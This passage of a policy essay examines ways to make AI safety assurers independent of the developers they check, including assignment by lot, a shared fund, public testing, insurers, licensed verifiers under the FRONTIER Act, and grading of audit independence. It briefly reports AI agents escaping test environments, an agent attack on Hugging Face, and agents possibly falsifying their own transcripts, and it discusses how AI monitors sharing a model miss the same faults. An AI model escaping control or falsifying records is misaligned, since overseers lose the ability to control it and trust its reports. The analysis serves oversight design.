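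The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" it knows of. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would keep doing so. He neither confirmed nor disputed the number in these statements.

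If the allegation is accurate, the public record was far from complete, but OpenAI may not have broken a reporting law. An agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have might count as a loss of control, yet SB 53 wouldn't require a report if nobody was hurt and the deception rule didn't apply. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. The company's proposal would require developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation, when the 80 alleged incidents took place.

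The state's number also comes from OpenAI, so it is not an independent count. It can show that OpenAI knew of more incidents than it had published, but not how many OpenAI failed to notice. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Other victims may not have noticed that they were attacked, so OpenAI may not know about those incidents.

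A dated list of the 80 incidents would be much more useful than the total. Suppose outside researchers had independently found 20 incidents that met the same definition. If all 20 were on OpenAI's list, that would be some evidence that the list was nearly complete. If only ten were, the formula would give an estimate of about 160 incidents in all.

### When the tester is part of the incident

Some incidents happen during tests that an outside contractor helped set up. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers, was involved in incidents at Meta and Google. Its involvement doesn't show that it was at fault, since a developer may have given Irregular the wrong settings or failed to supervise its own model. But Irregular would face a self-review threat if either company asked it to decide what went wrong.

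For example, an agent might reach the internet because somebody left a connection open in the test environment. The contractor that built the environment could blame the model's behaviour, and the developer could blame the contractor. The contractor might also record the event as a configuration error, which would keep it out of the incident count. It could sincerely believe this classification is right, because it is used to treating problems in the environment as engineering faults to fix.

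A contractor that works for several developers could still help an assurer a great deal. It may have logs that the developers don't control, and it might recognise the same fault at two companies that have never discussed it with each other. If the contracts allow it, an assurer could use those logs to build its second list of incidents. Somebody who wasn't involved in the test would need to check the contractor's own part in each incident.

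## What arrangements would take the choice away from the firm?

A regulator, a shared fund, a public testing body or an insurer could make some of the decisions that developers now make about their own assurers. Most of these arrangements would take one or two of the five decisions (appointment, payment, criteria, access and publication) away from the developer and leave it the rest. Some cheaper safeguards let the developer keep its choice but make it harder to misuse.

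### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

In an assignment system, a regulator keeps a list of qualified assurers and assigns one to each firm. It can match them by expertise or draw lots. The firm may still pay, but it can't replace an assurer whose report it dislikes. The earlier condition for honest reporting was p × L > q × V, where q is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report. Assignment brings q close to zero, so the condition holds even if exposure is unlikely.

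Assignment was among the Gujarat reforms that made auditors far more honest, but nobody has measured its separate effect there.

The United States came close to taking the choice of credit rating agency away from issuers of structured finance products (securities built from many loans). In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. The amendment would have created a board, with a majority of investors' representatives, to choose which agency gave each product its first rating. Issuers could still have bought further ratings.

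House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with an order for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea. The final law made Franken's system the default if the SEC decided a rule was necessary. The SEC's December 2012 report described the arguments on each side and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013, but no assignment rule followed. Critics had told the SEC that assigned agencies would have less reason to improve their methods, that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that it would be difficult to compare agencies' accuracy fairly. Nobody tested the system, so the SEC's inaction isn't evidence that it would have failed.

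Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make AI verifiers improve their methods. A regulator could restore some of that competition by giving more work to assurers whose results others can reproduce. This would work better for test scores than for judgements about acceptable risk.

The pool of assurers may also be too small for a meaningful lottery. Suppose a regulator has eight qualified evaluators on its list. Three have recently worked for the developer, one shares an investor with it, and two are busy, so the lottery would be between the remaining two.

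### Payment from a levy or shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They calculate that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set eligibility rules for assessors, choose and pay them, and move them to another company after a set period.

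The fund would both appoint and pay the assessors, which would make it more clearly their client. If it only paid them, they might still feel that they worked for the developer.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several audits.

If the fund is voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessor can stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent this, and American listed companies already pay compulsory fees towards the board that inspects their auditors. Another weakness is that Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund. The formula for contributions would also need work, because a developer that rents computing power records most of the cost as an operating expense and so might pay much less than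 one that builds its own data centres.

### Testing by a public body

A government agency that tests models itself can take all five decisions away from the developer, provided the law gives it access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared audits in nine settings, including aircraft safety, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing in concentrated industries where failures could badly hurt outsiders, risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive.

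Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave tests that don't need this access, and audits of governance and security, mostly to private firms under public oversight. Their comparison shows how governments have divided such work between public bodies and private firms. They did not directly measure how well each division catches problems, but assumed that a regime suited to its industry's conditions will be effective.

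A bill in Congress would make the National Security Agency (NSA) the reviewer of certain AI models before their release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to these models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill is with two House committees. President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides only for voluntary access.

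An agency that doesn't need the developer's money can still face political pressure. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a finding that delays the country's best model, and an intelligence agency may want to use a hacking ability instead of publicising it. Scholl observes that good evidence on vaccines has not kept them out of politics. The government could reduce this risk by giving the testing body a protected budget and a duty to publish, though much of what the NSA found would probably stay secret.

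Capacity is also a problem. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and security clearances, but a government agency would have to recruit many of the same experts.

### Insurers that choose the assessor

An insurer that must pay for a disaster has its own reason to want an honest assessment. Koivula and Tlaie recount that the German inspection associations known as TÜV began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

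Joshua Ronen, an accounting scholar at New York University, proposed a version for company accounts in 2002, after Enron's collapse. A company would buy insurance that repaid shareholders for losses caused by misstatements. The insurer would examine the company, quote a premium, and then choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the premium and the amount of cover, so investors could see how risky the insurer thought the company's accounts were. No major stock market has adopted the plan, so there is no good record of how it would work.

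AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished in 2026, proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer might still underprice a policy to win a developer's business, but it would have to pay claims from its own capital if the harm occurred. When a rating agency gives a generous rating, by contrast, investors bear most of the loss.

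The insurer has this incentive only for losses it would have to pay. Suppose an extra test costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, preventing an average of $100 million in damage a year. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion would save an average of only $1 million a year, so it would not order the test. Lawmakers could require higher policy limits, or the government could insure losses above the limit and set its own testing conditions. Neither would help much with a false figure for training compute, which may never lead to a claim.

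CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how they govern them or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check these things. Many insurers are also trying to avoid AI risk. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that new standard clauses excluding AI risks took effect in January 2026 and that policies that explicitly cover AI are still rare. A legal duty to buy insurance might push insurers to demand better evidence, but it could also leave developers unable to find a policy.

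### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants, licenses private organisations to oversee developers, and requires developers to buy their services. In theory, organisations close to the technology can update their methods faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. The nonprofit Fathom has turned a related idea into model legislation, which calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. Scholl points out that Fathom's version, unlike Hadfield and Clark's, does not let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties short of dropping a client.

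The most detailed federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its strictest rules apply to "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.

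The developer would still choose the verifier, but the bill would move several other decisions:

- The verifier would propose its own tests and metrics in its licence application, and Commerce would have to find the plan adequate.
- The developer would have to provide the records, systems and staff that the verifier reasonably needed. Refusal could cost up to $1 million a day.
- The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.
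- The developer would publish a copy within 30 days. It could remove trade secrets and some other information, but officials could have Commerce review a redaction that looked too broad.

Because the developer and the government would receive each report together, the developer could not negotiate changes to a finished report before the government saw it. The rule on metrics would still let a developer influence its criteria through its choice of verifier. If Commerce licensed one verifier that concentrates on cyberattacks and another that concentrates on biological weapons, a developer whose model is weakest on biology could choose the cyber specialist. The bill lets Commerce prevent this by setting the same minimum tests for every verifier.

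A separate annual audit, for a larger group of developers, would check whether each company followed its own published safety framework. Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but each company would still write its own and choose its risk thresholds. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, describes independent verification as a "crash test of the products themselves", not a check on whether a lab kept its word. The FRONTIER Act would require both, but only the verifier's assessment covers whether the company's promises were good enough.

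A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. However, the bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small organisations might refuse the work without such protection, but the protection would remove most of the legal liability that helps keep financial auditors honest.

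Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and cost, doing the minimum that the government requires. He argues that rating agencies also had official approval, and before 2008 a bank that met resistance from one agency could take its business to another. The penalties came too late and were too small. He notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Customers might not correct the problem either, since some would rather have new features than a stricter check on risks that fall mostly on other people.

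Fathom (2026) answers that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. The Foundation for American Innovation also defends the bill, as a way to use private expertise and capacity while Commerce controls the licences. The threat of revocation is most credible when other verifiers can take over the work. If only three hold licences and one already has a conflict with a developer, revoking another's licence would leave that developer with a single option. The government might then let a poor verifier continue, as it has avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

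Fathom has partly accepted the case against competition. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it favours compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary harms to people and property, and says a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. It leaves open whether there should be just one verifier, which would stop firms from shopping around for a verifier but would also end competition.

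### Where the bills stand

None of this is federal law. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its main author, Representative Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Instead, the sponsors began to revise it. On 19 November, co-sponsor Lori Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the bill does. The original bill would have barred many of those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by 29 November.

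Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both houses. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that a Republican president makes the scope and timing uncertain.

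AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut passed a broad AI law in spring 2026, apparently SB 5, which creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. Virginia has ordered a study.

Sources disagree about whether California's SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers writes that the bill failed this session, but the governor reportedly signed an amended version in September. AI Frontiers may be describing the original proposal. Either way, a developer should not assume that the original's shield from lawsuits exists.

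### Safeguards that leave the choice with the firm

Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules that could apply even while developers pay their auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait through a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and would let auditors define metrics instead of only validating those the developer has selected.

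Disclosure would be useful from the reformers as well. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Brundage's institute has received money from Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. Both funders could benefit if outside verification becomes common. The institute has also accepted donations from current non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, while METR refuses donations from any current employees of those companies.

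A limit on income from one client is harder to apply. The accountants' code generally requires the auditor of a listed company to step down if that client has provided more than 15% of the auditor's fees for five years in a row. An AI evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and only six companies signed the White House accord. An evaluator that specialized in these companies would also need income from other industries or from donors.

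Rotation reduces what an assurer can lose by being honest. In the running example, the client brings in $1 million of profit a year indefinitely, which is worth $10 million at a 10% discount rate. If the assurer must leave after two more years, the client is worth only about $1.7 million. With the same 40-point increase in the chance of dismissal and a $50 million penalty for exposure, honesty is the better choice once the chance of exposure is above 1.4%, down from 8%. But rotation does little without other checks, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed. It also wastes knowledge, because each new team has to learn how the developer works.

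A second assurer can recheck part of the first one's work, which is most useful if someone other than the developer chooses both the second assurer and the part to recheck. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but it doesn't require a different verifier to do it. The bill's sections on verifiers also don't require rotation, cooling-off periods or notice when a developer changes verifier, although Commerce could include some of these requirements in the conflict-of-interest rules it would have to write. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American audit firms, with power to withdraw accreditation.

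Public notice of dismissals makes it embarrassing to drop a critical assurer. An American listed company must report within four business days that its auditor has left and describe any recent serious disagreements with it. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule in Europe could have shown readers what FTI thought of X's decision to replace it with BDO.

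Guaranteed publication deals with ratings shopping more directly. In the earlier example, a developer with a true refusal rate of 80% reported 84.2% on average by publishing only the highest of three estimates. If it had to register each evaluation in advance and publish all three results, readers could take the mean, which would be 80% on average with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. The developer could still run a private trial first to learn which test gave the highest rate, so the rule would have to cover trials too.

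### Grading independence

Most rules treat an assurer as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales and reporting the lowest grade as the overall result. Many auditors now use AI models to check other AI models, and the second scale covers a problem this creates that the accountants' code was not written to address.

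| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | A separate organisation that the audited firm hires and pays | Someone else appoints and pays, and the auditor has enforceable access |
| Substrate: what technology do the two sides share? | The same model, tools and hosting | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | A different model family, supplier and tools | No shared learned components; anyone can repeat the key checks |
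| Evidence: who could have altered it unnoticed? | The agent, which wrote its own account | The provider, which controls the logs | Nobody after the records were signed and an outsider had witnessed them | Nobody before or after, because secure hardware verified how they were produced |

Two models that share technology tend to miss the same faults. If each misses a share p of faults and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

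p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two models each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are uncorrelated, both will miss the same 1% of faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, both models would miss the same 5% or so of faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the panel was marking AI-generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

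They illustrate the grades with an imaginary purchasing agent, but the grades can also be tested on a real case, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Its closest grade for principal is 2, because the investigators came from outside and took no fee, but OpenAI invited them and they had no enforceable right of access. It gets at most 1 for substrate, because agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and people did not repeat all of it.

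The evidence grade is also at most 1 because OpenAI controlled the records. It could be 0 for any conclusion that depended on a transcript the agents had falsified. The overall grade is therefore at most 1. If a regulator had appointed and paid the same team, the principal grade would have risen to 3, but the overall grade would still have been 1. The team would have needed tamper-evident records and another company's model to reach an overall grade of 2.

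This is a useful warning against reforming only payment and appointment, but the lowest grade also hides real improvements. An internal team with grades of 1, 1 and 1 gets the same result as a regulator's team with 3, 1 and 1, although most readers would trust the second more. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the three scales are not directly comparable, and a reader should see all three grades, not only the lowest. They tested their method only on a mathematical model with assumed values.

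The grade also does not cover the choice of questions. A badly designed audit with a high grade produces what they call "well-attested irrelevance". They propose that auditors state separately what each important record covers and leaves out. In the Hugging Face case, that statement would have to mention the limits on the investigation's dates and subjects.

### People, secrets and access

Every design needs people who understand how developers train and test models, and many of those people have worked for developers. Koivula and Tlaie add that some still own shares they cannot yet sell. A strict cooling-off rule would exclude these experts just when a new regulator or fund needed staff. A shorter ban, only on checking a former employer, would exclude fewer of them. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could check Google once she had sold her shares. Verifiers could also subcontract specialist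 work, which the FRONTIER Act would allow if subcontractors followed the same rules on conflicts and confidentiality.

Secrecy is easier to manage when the assessor reports to a public authority. A developer that won't publish a training method may accept Commerce staff reading about it. The FRONTIER Act would give officials the full report on request and exempt it from public records requests. Those officials could then judge whether the redactions hid a danger. Ordinary readers of METR's Anthropic assessment can't judge that, and under the Act they would have to trust the officials to do it.

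Control over access is the hardest of the three to take away from the developer, because it runs the computers and employs the people who understand them. A legal right to records removes the assessor's fear of not being invited back, a fear that influenced METR and Redwood's report. The developer can still dispute what information is "reasonably necessary", answer slowly or send ten million files without a guide. An assessor also can't request a log it doesn't know exists, so it needs the developer's employees to feel free to mention one.
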